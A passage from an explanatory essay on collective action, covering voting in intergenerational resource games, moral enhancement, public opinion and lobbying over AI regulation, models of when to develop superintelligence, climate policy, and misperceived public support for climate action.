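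The vote helped so much partly because it let a pool survive with fewer cooperators. Suppose cooperators take exactly 10 units and everyone else takes 20. When people decide alone, all five must cooperate for the pool to survive, and if 68% of people are cooperators, that happens 15% of the time. Under the vote, three of the five are enough, which happens 81% of the time. The vote also raised the share of cooperators to 88%, at which a pool would survive 99% of the time.

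More than 12% of people may care too little about the next generation to hold back when they decide alone. Some of the other 20% who took too much were probably afraid of being the only one to hold back, but voting also lowers the expected cost of generosity. A vote for restraint costs the voter something only if the other four are split two against two, which happens about 7% of the time when 88% of players cooperate. The expected cost of a generous vote is then 0.7 units, compared with 10 units for a player who decides alone. Someone who cares only slightly about the next generation would therefore vote to protect it but drain the pool when deciding alone.

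*Voting and (im)moral behavior*, a series of experiments, found no evidence in its first two studies that deciding by vote makes people behave worse, although sharing a decision could make selfishness easier because nobody feels fully responsible.

But the vote has to bind everyone. When it bound only three of the five players and the other two could take what they liked, far fewer pools survived. In simulations based on the players' real choices, 1.5% of pools lasted 15 generations under the partial vote and 84% under the full one. Hauser and colleagues compare the partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that set limits for only some countries.

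Real generations face a harder version of this game because they can't see exactly how much is safe to take, and they may have to sacrifice years of economic growth. Personal interest in the future seems to help. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density* (Chang, Kristensen and colleagues, 2021), players given a 50% chance of inheriting the pool themselves generally cooperated more.

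### Would we need better people?

In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that institutions won't be enough, because human morality evolved in small groups with simple tools. We care most about family and friends, the near future, and harm we cause directly. We feel little responsibility for harm that we merely allow, or that we cause together with millions of others. These habits did limited damage when one person could kill only a few neighbours. Now a small group could release an engineered virus, and billions of people can change the climate without feeling guilty.

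They say democracy doesn't solve this, because voters have the same limits as everyone else and punish politicians who ask for sacrifices. They want better moral education, but point out that technology has advanced far more than morality in the 2,500 years since the first great moral teachers. They therefore also want scientists to look for drugs or genetic changes that would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice.

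The philosopher John Harris objected that such treatment would take away our freedom to do wrong, and that doing right is no virtue without that freedom. Persson and Savulescu reply that kind people are no less free than cruel ones, because kind people still make their own choices, even though they have stronger reasons to help. They also think preventing mass murder would be worth losing some freedom, if that were necessary.

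The practical objections are harder to answer. Oxytocin, a hormone that early studies linked to trust, was one of Persson and Savulescu's leading examples. Later experiments suggested that it can increase favouritism towards one's own group, and a large replication led by Carolyn Declerck (2020) found no overall effect on trust. Persson and Savulescu accept that the science is at an early stage and may not produce results in time, and argue only that the stakes justify the research. They also accept that morally imperfect people would have to develop the treatment and decide who receives it, but say the same is true of moral education.

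The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) that human nature is more flexible than this. Campaigns against slavery and cruelty to animals widened people's concern far beyond the small group without any change in biology. Persson and Savulescu's best answer is that those changes took generations, and a dangerous technology may not leave that much time.

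Hauser's game suggests how much cooperation would have to improve. About 98% of players would have to cooperate, up from 68%, for a pool to have a 90% chance of surviving one generation of individual choices. A treatment that missed even one person in twenty would fall short. Voting achieved a higher survival rate without any treatment. But a vote can't stop someone with a private laboratory, so Persson and Savulescu's worry remains for dangers of that kind.

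### What voters think about AI

Opinion polls on AI show little indifference. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 39% of Americans think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, and that 79% expect it to reduce the number of jobs. When Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm, surveyed 6,594 people in March, 57% thought AI was moving too fast and 2% too slowly. In July, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 89% of adults wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 80% wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky one.

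It costs nothing to support a rule in a survey. But a September poll by Quinnipiac University mentioned a price, and 86% still supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported that result alongside an October poll by AP-NORC, which asked what mattered most to people's votes:

| Issue | Share naming it among the most important |
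|---|---|
| The economy | 85% |
| Cost of living | 84% |
| Health care | 69% |
| The Iran war | 64% |
| Artificial intelligence | 35% |

The gap is probably wider when people can choose only one issue. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), taken for the November midterms, about four in ten voters chose the economy and three in ten the state of democracy, leaving about three in ten for everything else. Still, Gizmodo reported that AI ranked above guns, climate change and abortion in Blue Rose's polling. Alec Tyson, a pollster at Ipsos quoted in TechYes (2026), thinks there is "a certain amount of oxygen" for top issues and that AI hasn't yet become urgent enough to get national attention as one of them.

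This pattern looks more like scarce attention than a lack of concern. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6% of senior congressional staff surveyed in April named AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters. A politician who believes voters will put other issues first has little to fear from ignoring a rule that 80% of people want, especially when AI companies are spending heavily on elections.

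People do react when AI affects them directly. In the Quinnipiac poll, 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community, which fits Persson and Savulescu's account of a morality focused on what is near. But this also means that support for slowing AI doesn't depend on people caring about the distant future, because many already have reasons to want it, such as their jobs.

### When living people gain from speed

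So far, a longer view and more careful thought have both favoured caution. On one argument, however, well-informed people alive today would want to hurry, to the detriment of later generations. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) sets future generations aside and asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal illness, because everyone alive today will otherwise die within decades.

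In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence ends ageing and gives them 1,400 years, the life expectancy of someone who kept a healthy 20-year-old's risk of death for ever. If launching it carries a chance *x* of killing everyone, then launching at once raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97%.

That model compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Waiting is worthwhile as long as a year of research saves more expected life than is lost to ordinary deaths in that year. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. The first three rows below come from Bostrom's formula. In the last row, the risk is the same but the goal is to give humanity the best chance of surviving in the long run, assuming that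 other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year.

| Whose interest | Risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with 10 years left | 48% | 4 months |
| Someone with 40 years left | 19% | 9 years |
| Someone with 60 years left | 13% | 13 years |
| Humanity in the long run | 1% | 38 years |

About six in ten people alive at the start of a 38-year wait would be dead by the end. This creates a real conflict of interest between the old and the young, and also between the living and the unborn. Bostrom adds that the sick and the poor also have more to gain from an early launch. Family love doesn't clearly resolve the conflict, because people care about their grandparents as well as their grandchildren.

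In his more detailed models, the best plan is often to move quickly until the technology exists, then pause for months or a few years while safety researchers test the real system. Olle Häggström, a mathematician who has long warned about AI, nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for acceleration and finds that position "abhorrent".

This result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the same formula implies that the average person should wait about 20 years, until the risk was near 6%. The polls also suggest that most living people don't want this gamble. They may doubt the promised benefits, or they may care about more than their own life expectancy.

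In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposes that AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. How long people should run it depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them. If it loses value slowly, as in a common textbook formula, they should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it loses value somewhat faster, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the extinction risk is 2% a year, they shouldn't start under either assumption.

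People would accept more risk from AI if it also lengthened their lives, because additional wealth is worth less and less while extra years keep their value. If AI also halved the death rate, people in the cautious case would accept a one-off risk of 29% instead of 5%. When Jones gives more weight to future generations, the acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI brings no medical benefits. Because all later generations would live longer too, adding those benefits raises it to about 90% in his most extreme case, where AI also brings unlimited wealth.

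Jones's model compares using AI now with never using it, and without AI, future people also lose the longer lives. If waiting is possible, they can have the same benefits at a lower risk, as Jones acknowledges, so they wouldn't necessarily want us to hurry. The conflict between present and future people is therefore about speed. Asking people to care more won't resolve it, since concern for someone dying of cancer today is also a reason to go faster. Better medicine could reduce the conflict. Bostrom finds that if treatments for ageing arrived without superintelligence, living people who don't discount the future heavily would be willing to wait much longer.

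## Greed: how companies with much to lose shape the rules

Most Americans support AI rules that Congress hasn't passed, and voters' scattered attention is only part of the reason. The companies that would have to obey these rules think about them far more than voters do. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups organise more easily than large ones because each member has more at stake.

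Suppose a safety rule would cost five firms $1 billion each and give 100 million people $100 each. The public would gain $10 billion and the firms would lose $5 billion, for a net gain of $5 billion. Suppose also that either side could shift the rule's chance of passing by one percentage point by spending $5 million on lobbying. That shift is worth $10 million to each firm and $1 to each citizen. Any one of the firms would therefore profit by paying for the whole campaign. Citizens could fund a campaign of the same size with five cents each, but no single contribution would make a difference, and collecting each one would cost more than five cents.

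The firms in this example needn't be greedy, since most people would spend $5 million to avoid an expected loss of $10 million. The citizens needn't be very selfish either. Donating $100 to the campaign raises the rule's chances by only one in five million, but that is worth $2,000 to the public and costs the firms' owners $1,000, a net gain of $1,000. Someone who trusted these figures and valued a stranger's dollar at more than ten cents should therefore donate, but few people could know the figures.

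Changing the rules could also help. Since society gains $5 billion overall, the public could compensate the firms in full and still be $50 per person better off. The firms would then have no reason to fight.

Large groups do sometimes win. Olson pointed out that trade unions and professional bodies attract members with benefits that non-members don't get. The political scientist James Q. Wilson added that one energetic campaigner can do the organising for everyone else, as Ralph Nader did for car safety in the 1960s.

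### Does climate policy fail between countries or within them?

Economists usually explain weak climate policy as free-riding by countries. Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, put the blame on distributive conflict instead, meaning a struggle inside each country between those who gain and those who lose from a policy. In their strongest forms, the two theories predict different things:

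| | Free-riding between countries | Conflict within countries |
|---|---|---|
| What a government responds to | What other governments do | Which side is stronger at home |
| With no treaty against free-riding | Little or no action | Action wherever the winners are stronger |
| If a large country pulls out | The others do less | The others carry on as before |

Aklin and Mildenberger reviewed policy data, archives and interviews with officials, and found that governments adopted climate policies whatever other countries did, and with or without a treaty to stop free-riding. Finland, for example, began taxing carbon in 1990, two years before governments signed the first UN climate convention.

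Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, replied that ordinary models of free-riding don't predict that countries will copy each other or do nothing, so the evidence doesn't count against those models. Suppose, for example, that avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide is worth $100 to the world, and one country receives a tenth of that. The country will make every cut that costs it less than $10 a tonne, with or without a treaty, and will keep making them even if its neighbour stops. It still free-rides, because it skips the cuts that cost between $10 and $100.

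The reply defends the free-riding theory in a way that makes it harder to test. Aklin and Mildenberger, who published a response (2023), had already argued in their original article that subtler versions of the theory fit the same facts as explanations based on domestic conflict. If so, those facts don't favour either account.

One way to separate the two is to compare what a country does with what would benefit it even if no other country acted. During Donald Trump's first term, the US government estimated that a tonne of carbon dioxide did between $1 and $7 of damage inside the United States, compared with about $50 worldwide under the previous administration's method. The United States has never had a national carbon price, even at $7. Free-riding can't explain the lack of a price that low, because Americans would gain from one whatever China did. It could explain why a country stops at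 $7 instead of $50. But Sweden taxes carbon at more than $100 a tonne, with exemptions for some industries, although its ten million people receive only a tiny share of the benefit.

Voters don't seem to insist that other countries go first. Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, surveyed people in 26 countries and found little enthusiasm for cutting fossil fuel use only if others did the same. They found more support for punishing polluting countries through trade or public criticism. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, ran three experiments in ten countries with high emissions. Support for ambitious policy at home rose when a foreign government promised to act unconditionally, but not when it promised to act only if others did.

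These survey results differ from the public goods game, in which about half of players give more when others do. People give up nothing by answering a survey, and a person can think their country has a duty to act and still resent paying more for petrol. Even so, the surveys make it hard to argue that governments hold back because voters refuse to go first.

The two theories also overlap. In *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*, Genovese argues that the costs of climate action fall heavily on fossil fuel producers, who lobby against it or pass the costs on to customers. When they succeed at home, their countries become unreliable partners abroad. To other governments, a government that has given in to its coal industry looks the same as one that is free-riding.

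### What lobbying achieved

The Waxman–Markey bill of 2009 came closer than any other to putting a national cap on American greenhouse gas emissions. It would have let companies trade permits to emit. The House of Representatives passed it, but it died in the Senate. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against it, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*. That was about 14% of all recorded lobbying spending at the time, climatechange.ie reported.

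The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated how much lobbying changed the bill's chances. They used share price movements as those chances changed to work out which listed companies stood to gain or lose, then compared those stakes with each company's lobbying. According to emLab, an environmental economics group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, they found that companies that stood to lose lobbied more effectively than those that stood to gain. All the lobbying together cut the bill's chances from 55% to 42%. Meng and Rode valued the expected climate damage from that drop at $60 billion, or about $86 for every dollar companies spent on lobbying.

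The estimate depends on a model of how companies choose what to spend, and it implies a smaller role for lobbying than the headline figure suggests. The bill had a 45% chance of failing even without lobbying. Given that it did fail, the figures imply only about a one-in-five chance that lobbying caused the failure.

Meng and Rode also conclude that giving free permits to carefully chosen companies would have improved the bill's chances. This is the same kind of compensation as in Olson's example, and it works on companies that care only about profit. It also means paying polluters, which many people find unfair.

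Exxon is the best-documented case of a company misleading the public about a danger, which is worse than the ordinary self-interest of lobbying to avoid a loss. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) compared all 16 known temperature forecasts that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with observed temperatures. Between 63% and 83% of the forecasts were accurate, depending on the measure. They averaged 0.2°C of warming per decade, about the same as forecasts by independent scientists. In public, the company exaggerated the uncertainty and disparaged the kind of climate models its own scientists were using.

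Two of the three researchers have advised people suing oil companies, and Exxon says that its critics draw the wrong conclusions from its documents. But the forecasts are documented, and anyone can compare them with measured temperatures. They also show the limits of a law that only requires companies to study the harm they do. Exxon studied that harm, and its scientists published some of the results in academic journals, but the company's advertisements reached far more people.

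### AI companies and the midterms

AI companies are trying to shape the rules that govern them. Washington lobbyists earned a record sum of almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Fortune reported that eleven large technology companies spent $20 million on lobbying in the first three months of 2026, and that Meta spent more than a third of it. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and again spent more than OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

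AI companies, executives and investors also gave money to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from these donors to super PACs and related organisations. The centre campaigns for limits on this kind of spending.

Much of the fight is over whether states or Congress should regulate AI. California and New York have passed safety laws for the most powerful AI models, and many companies want Congress to override them with a single national law (pre-emption). Fifty different sets of rules would be expensive to follow, and a model released in one state is available in all of them. Opponents fear that Congress will cancel the state laws and replace them with little. In 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing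 AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Trump then signed an executive order telling federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court.

The industry split over how strictly to regulate AI. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, wants light regulation and one national rulebook (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic itself donated to a related nonprofit on condition that it not spend the money on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*), but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million.

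The biggest clash between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, a New York politician who helped write his state's AI safety law and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

By November, the political spending was going badly for almost everyone behind it. Stan reports that AI super PACs had spent $79 million across 68 seats. The most they spent on a competitive general election race was in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballots. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said that AI money in politics clearly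 wasn't working.

White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, warns against relying on the AI groups' own success rates, because the groups give small sums to many candidates who are certain to win. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network whose methods the AI groups copied, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive races.

These results are weak evidence that money doesn't matter. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and many of the defeated candidates were Republicans who might have lost anyway. A candidate who wins a safe seat with an industry's help may also favour that industry when voting on a bill. But the results fit one part of Olson's argument, because the imbalance he describes is greatest when citizens must spend time or money to be heard, and voting against a data centre takes almost no effort.

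Employees also limited what the companies' leaders could do. Brockman and his wife had been expected to give Leading the Future another $25 million. According to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, he told OpenAI's staff in June that he had no plans to do so because the group had become a distraction at the company. A month later, some of those staff pledged a total of over $200,000 to a rival super PAC that supports stricter rules.

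### Who gains when AI companies ask for rules

Anthropic's support for regulation looks odd from Olson's point of view, since he would expect companies to fight rules that cost them money. One explanation is regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the government to write or enforce rules for the industry's benefit. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, accused Anthropic of this in October 2025, saying it was spreading fear to get the rules it wanted. He has made the same accusation about Amodei's recent proposals for pacing AI development.

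A company can benefit from regulatory capture even when the resulting rule costs it money. Suppose safety tests cost every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 40% for a start-up that earns $50 million. The large company might accept the cost if the rule would drive such competitors out of the market.

The companies argue for regulation by describing a prisoner's dilemma. A company that spends months testing its model may lose customers to one that doesn't, so even a careful company will test too little unless the law makes every company test properly. Like the fine in that game, a law can leave every company better off. A rule that would benefit Anthropic therefore wouldn't necessarily hurt the public. Everyone gains if the rule benefits Anthropic by stopping rivals from skipping safety tests, but customers pay higher prices if it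 does so by burdening small competitors with paperwork they can't afford.

California's 2025 AI law, which Anthropic endorsed, places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Because the law spares start-ups, it is some evidence against the charge that Anthropic supports regulation to shut out smaller rivals. Anthropic also lobbies on export controls, where self-interest is harder to rule out. Restricting China's access to advanced chips may make the world safer, but it certainly holds back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

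In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, makes a more careful criticism than Sacks does. He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but says it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Amodei isn't worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Karpf thinks that the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they get in its way.

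The share sale is weaker evidence than Karpf suggests, because a chief executive who sincerely believed that a careful company must stay at the front of AI development would also want the money. Outsiders would struggle to tell a sincere Amodei from a cynical one.

Karpf's point about enforcement doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Amodei wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the law requires them and heavy fines back them up. Evaluators who depend on the company for access, and perhaps hope for a much better-paid job there, may come to resemble Enron's auditors.

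OpenAI's record supports Karpf's suspicion that such positions can change. In 2023 Altman asked senators to create an agency that would license powerful models. Two years later, he told them that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. His change of mind may have been sincere, but it also suited a company with much more to lose from delay. Any company can withdraw a voluntary promise, so such promises are less reliable than laws.

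### Would a different chief executive act differently?

If greedy leaders are the cause, replacing them should change what their companies do, but if the cause is the system that rewards them, the new leaders should end up acting much like the old ones.

The oil company BP comes close to a real test of whether a new leader can change a company's course, and most of the change there didn't last. In 2020 its new chief executive, Bernard Looney, promised to cut oil and gas production by 40% by 2030. Oil prices rose after Russia invaded Ukraine, BP's shares did worse than its rivals', and in 2023 Looney reduced the target to 25%. He left that year over undisclosed relationships with colleagues. In 2025 his successor dropped the target and increased spending on oil and gas, while an activist investor with a large stake pressed for higher returns.

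OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit so that its work wouldn't have to make anyone a profit. By 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so it created a company whose investors could earn only a limited return, with anything above the limit going to the nonprofit. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he hadn't been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days.

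Greed explains only part of the revolt. Many employees were about to sell shares at a high price, but the board had also barely explained its decision, and many people liked Altman. Still, the board couldn't use its legal power to replace him, because that power depended on people who could take their skills and money elsewhere.

In October 2025 OpenAI finished turning its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Some of the money investors had promised depended on this restructuring, which abolished the caps on their returns. The nonprofit kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the board. The attorneys general of Delaware and California also insisted that directors put the mission ahead of shareholders' returns in decisions about safety. OpenAI had earlier planned to end the nonprofit's control, and might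 have done so without the regulators.

Anthropic is an even better test of whether different people would behave differently, because its founders left OpenAI partly over concerns about safety. They made it a public benefit corporation from the start and gave the power to appoint most of the board to a trust whose members own no shares. Five years later, the two companies differ in real ways, such as which AI laws they support. But both sell the most powerful models they can build, and Campaign Legal Center notes that both are worth close to $1 trillion and are moving towards a stock market listing.

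A valuation that high makes waiting very expensive. If investors want a return of 10% a year, delaying all of a company's future profits by one year cuts its value by about 9%. For a $1 trillion company, that is a loss of about $91 billion, even if it loses no customers to its rivals. Even a chief executive who didn't care about money would have to explain that loss to shareholders.

Selling shares to the public will give Anthropic more shareholders, many of whom may know little about its mission. Under Delaware law, only shareholders, not the people the company might harm, can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose. But a listed company must tell investors about serious risks and can be sued for misleading them. Exxon's record shows that these duties don't guarantee honesty.

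However, leaders aren't interchangeable. *Managing with Style* (2003), by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar, followed executives who moved between large companies and found that they kept recognisable habits, such as how much they borrowed and how many companies they bought. Some leaders also don't answer to investors. Mark Zuckerberg's own motives matter a great deal at Meta because he controls most of the votes and could slow its AI work without asking any other shareholder.

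At most AI companies, a more conscientious chief executive would probably change policies at the margins but not the decision to compete. Human motives still shape that decision through a chain of people, from savers who want a good pension, to fund managers who want to keep those savers' business, to executives who want to keep their jobs. Most of them are self-interested in the ordinary way, and few ever decide to endanger anyone.

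### Who benefits from blaming individuals

In *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022), the behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein argue that companies have encouraged people to blame individuals for problems rather than the system of rules and incentives. BP helped to popularise the personal "carbon footprint", which invites people to count their own emissions rather than ask why fossil fuels are so cheap. American drinks and packaging companies paid for campaigns against litterbugs while opposing laws to require deposits on bottles.

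Chater and Loewenstein include themselves in the criticism. Like many behavioural scientists, they had spent years looking for nudges, small changes in how people see their choices that might lead them to save more or waste less. Nudges usually have little effect. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) examined trials by two large American nudge units and found that the average nudge changed behaviour by 1.4 percentage points.

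The more serious charge is that small remedies reduce support for large ones. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and Loewenstein found that people were less willing to back a carbon tax when they could also choose a nudge towards green electricity. But the effect disappeared when the researchers told people how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who helped popularise nudges, argues that warnings that one reform will undermine another are often speculative, and that governments can use both nudges and taxes.

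The argument also has a gap. Oil companies like to blame consumers, but that doesn't prove that consumers are blameless, just as Olah's reasons for blaming incentives didn't prove him wrong. Systems change only when individuals vote, campaign or resign, so telling people that their own behaviour doesn't matter could make them passive.

Companies can also benefit from blaming the system. An oil company can say it merely meets demand, and an AI company can say its competitors leave it no choice. Both statements may be partly true. But companies also help shape the system by lobbying, so it is reasonable to ask whether a company that blames the rules is spending money to change them or to keep them.

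## False beliefs about other people, and political polarisation

Cooperation can fail even when nobody profits from the failure, because people can be wrong about one another. Suppose 100 neighbours share a private road. All are conditional cooperators, meaning that each would pay for repairs if they expected more than half of the others to pay. If each guesses that only 43 others would pay, nobody pays, and seeing the unrepaired road leads them to guess even lower the next year.

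This is a trust game with 100 players. The residents' association could fix the road by fining people who don't pay, or just by pinning up a list of everyone willing to pay. Psychologists call the neighbours' mistake pluralistic ignorance, which means that most members of a group hold a view but wrongly believe that most of the others don't. The perception gap is the difference between what people think or want and what others believe they think or want.

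The economists Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk added four questions on climate change to a Gallup poll of 129,902 people in 125 countries. *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (2024) reports that 69% of people said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, 86% thought people in their country should try to fight it, and 89% wanted their government to do more. But when asked how many out of 100 compatriots would give the 1%, people guessed 43 on average. The average guess was too low in all 125 countries.

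| | Said they would give 1% | Average guess about compatriots |
|---|---|---|
| World | 69% | 43% |
| China | 81% | 56% |
| Germany | 68% | 40% |
| India | 64% | 36% |
| Japan | 49% | 24% |
| United States | 48% | 33% |

Willingness to pay varied with self-interest. In the hottest fifth of countries, where people have more to fear from warming, 77% were willing to pay, compared with 64% in the coldest fifth.

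People who guessed that more people were willing to give were also more willing themselves, by 0.46 percentage points for each extra point in the guess. This is close to the result of the public goods game, in which Zurich students gave 0.425 tokens more for each extra token others gave. If the guess causes the willingness, telling everyone the true figure would raise willingness from 69% to 81%, and announcing each new figure in turn would eventually raise it to about 91%. But willingness may instead cause the guess, since people tend to assume that others are like themselves.

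### Did they mean it?

People can tell an interviewer that they would give 1% of their income without having to give it. To check the answers against actual giving, the researchers had put the same question to about 2,000 Americans, who also divided $450 between themselves and a climate charity. The researchers carried out a random selection of these choices with real money. People who had said yes to the 1% gave $81 (43%) more than people who had said no, so the answers do indicate who is more willing to give. But these figures imply that people who said no still gave about $188, and the answers don't show that 69% would pay every month.

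German data give more reason for doubt. Sevincer, Hostlowsky and colleagues (2026), in *Public support for climate action is underestimated in the German political domain*, asked another national sample the 1% question, this time online. Their results imply that about 41% said yes, compared with 68% in the Gallup poll. Gallup's interviewers spoke to people directly, which may have made saying no more embarrassing. Opinion may also have shifted in the two or three years between the surveys.

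The harshest test comes from the psychologist Kevin Tiede and two colleagues, whose experiments in Germany and the United States Milligan (2026) describes in *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action*. They asked people whether they would donate 1% of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, then gave them the chance to do it:

| | Actual share | Average guess |
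|---|---|---|
| Said they would donate | 37% | 34% |
| Donated | 4% | 23% |

These people guessed almost correctly what others would say but were far too optimistic about what they would do. Tiede warns that the two rows aren't directly comparable, because people might have given more with time to think and a choice of charity. Still, the result reverses the usual argument, because if people guess 23% and the true figure is 4%, accurate information gives a conditional cooperator a reason to do less.

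Tiede's team also has a more mundane explanation for perception gaps. The University of Erfurt's *New study on climate action published* explains that people are bad at estimating percentages and drift towards the middle, so they guess too low for large majorities and too high for small minorities. That probably accounts for part of the gap in the 125-country survey, but it can't easily explain all of it. In Japan and the United States the true figure was already close to half, yet people guessed 24% and 33%. Perhaps they are too cynical about their compatriots, or perhaps they were predicting who would really pay, in which case they may have been more accurate than the survey.

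### What happens when people learn the truth

Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024), in *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change*, tested the remedy in a survey of 8,000 Americans. They told some people that 62% of Americans try to fight global warming, and others that 79% think people should try. Participants then divided $450 as before. The first message raised donations by $12 (about 5%) and the second by $16 (about 6%). The messages worked best on people who doubted that humans are changing the climate. These people normally gave $142 less than believers, and learning that most Americans try to act reduced the difference by about a quarter.

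The same survey measured how altruistic people were. Other things being equal, someone more altruistic than about five in six Americans gave $52 more than the average person. Someone whose estimate of the 79% figure was higher than about five in six people's gave $14 more. These are correlations, but they suggest that concern for others matters more than beliefs about others in this kind of decision. Andre and colleagues argue that beliefs are much easier to change than altruism, and a single sentence did change them.

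Later results have been weaker. In Tiede's experiments, people who heard that 68% were willing to donate became more likely to say they would donate too, but the information had no clear effect on what they gave. In *Information on public opinion has lasting effects on second-order climate beliefs* (2026), Barnfield, Szewach and colleagues showed half of 2,801 Germans a summary of real polls before the 2021 election. Two weeks later, this half still gave higher estimates of their compatriots' support for climate action, but their own attitudes and plans had barely changed.

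Beliefs about foreigners may matter more. Barnfield and colleagues cite an experiment by the political scientists Matto Mildenberger and Dustin Tingley, in which Americans became more supportive of a climate agreement with China after learning that 98% of Chinese people believe global warming is happening. Most Americans know less about opinion in China than in their own country, so accurate information may correct more of their beliefs.

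In the opening example, each neighbour wanted to pay for the road as long as they believed that half the others would pay too. Most climate action doesn't work this way. Someone deciding whether to give up a holiday flight may well learn that most people care about the climate and still prefer to fly.

### Officials who think voters won't pay

A minister's false beliefs about the public can do more damage than a voter's. *United Nations Environment Assembly attendees underestimate public willingness to contribute* (Fang, Ettinger and Innocenti, 2025) surveyed 191 people at the UN's main environmental meeting. On average, they guessed that 37% of the world would give the 1%, which is lower than the public's own guess about their compatriots. At least 24 of them were active negotiators, according to the University of Oxford (2025).

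Sevincer and colleagues emailed 6,074 German politicians and got 1,599 replies, some of which may have come from staff. The replies imply an average guess that about 12% of the public would say yes, when 41% had said yes online and 68% had said yes to Gallup. Politicians of every party also underestimated how far people would accept climate taxes and laws. But they judged support for information campaigns about right, and they overestimated how much of a spare euro people would give to a climate group.

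Politicians may guess low partly because of who they hear from. Sevincer and colleagues cite earlier research in which politicians had more contact with conservative and wealthy citizens than with others. Experience can also lead politicians to guess low. Voters in Washington State, which leans Democratic, rejected a carbon tax in 2016 and a carbon fee in 2018 by clear margins. In France, a rise in fuel tax set off the yellow vest protests of 2018, and the government abandoned it. A politician who has watched this happen may reasonably treat 68% as an upper limit. The risk is that politicians use the 12% figure as an excuse never to find out how much support there is.

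### Disliking the other side

People are also mistaken about how their political opponents feel about them. Affective polarisation means dislike of the other party's supporters, rather than disagreement with their policies. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0, very cold, to 100, very warm. In one American survey, *Why partisans feel hated*, Democrats gave Republicans an average of 19 degrees and Republicans gave Democrats 18. Most people still thought the other side disliked them more than it did. Because the scale stops at 0, they can't have overestimated the hostility by more than 19 degrees on average, and the rest of the hostility they perceived was real.

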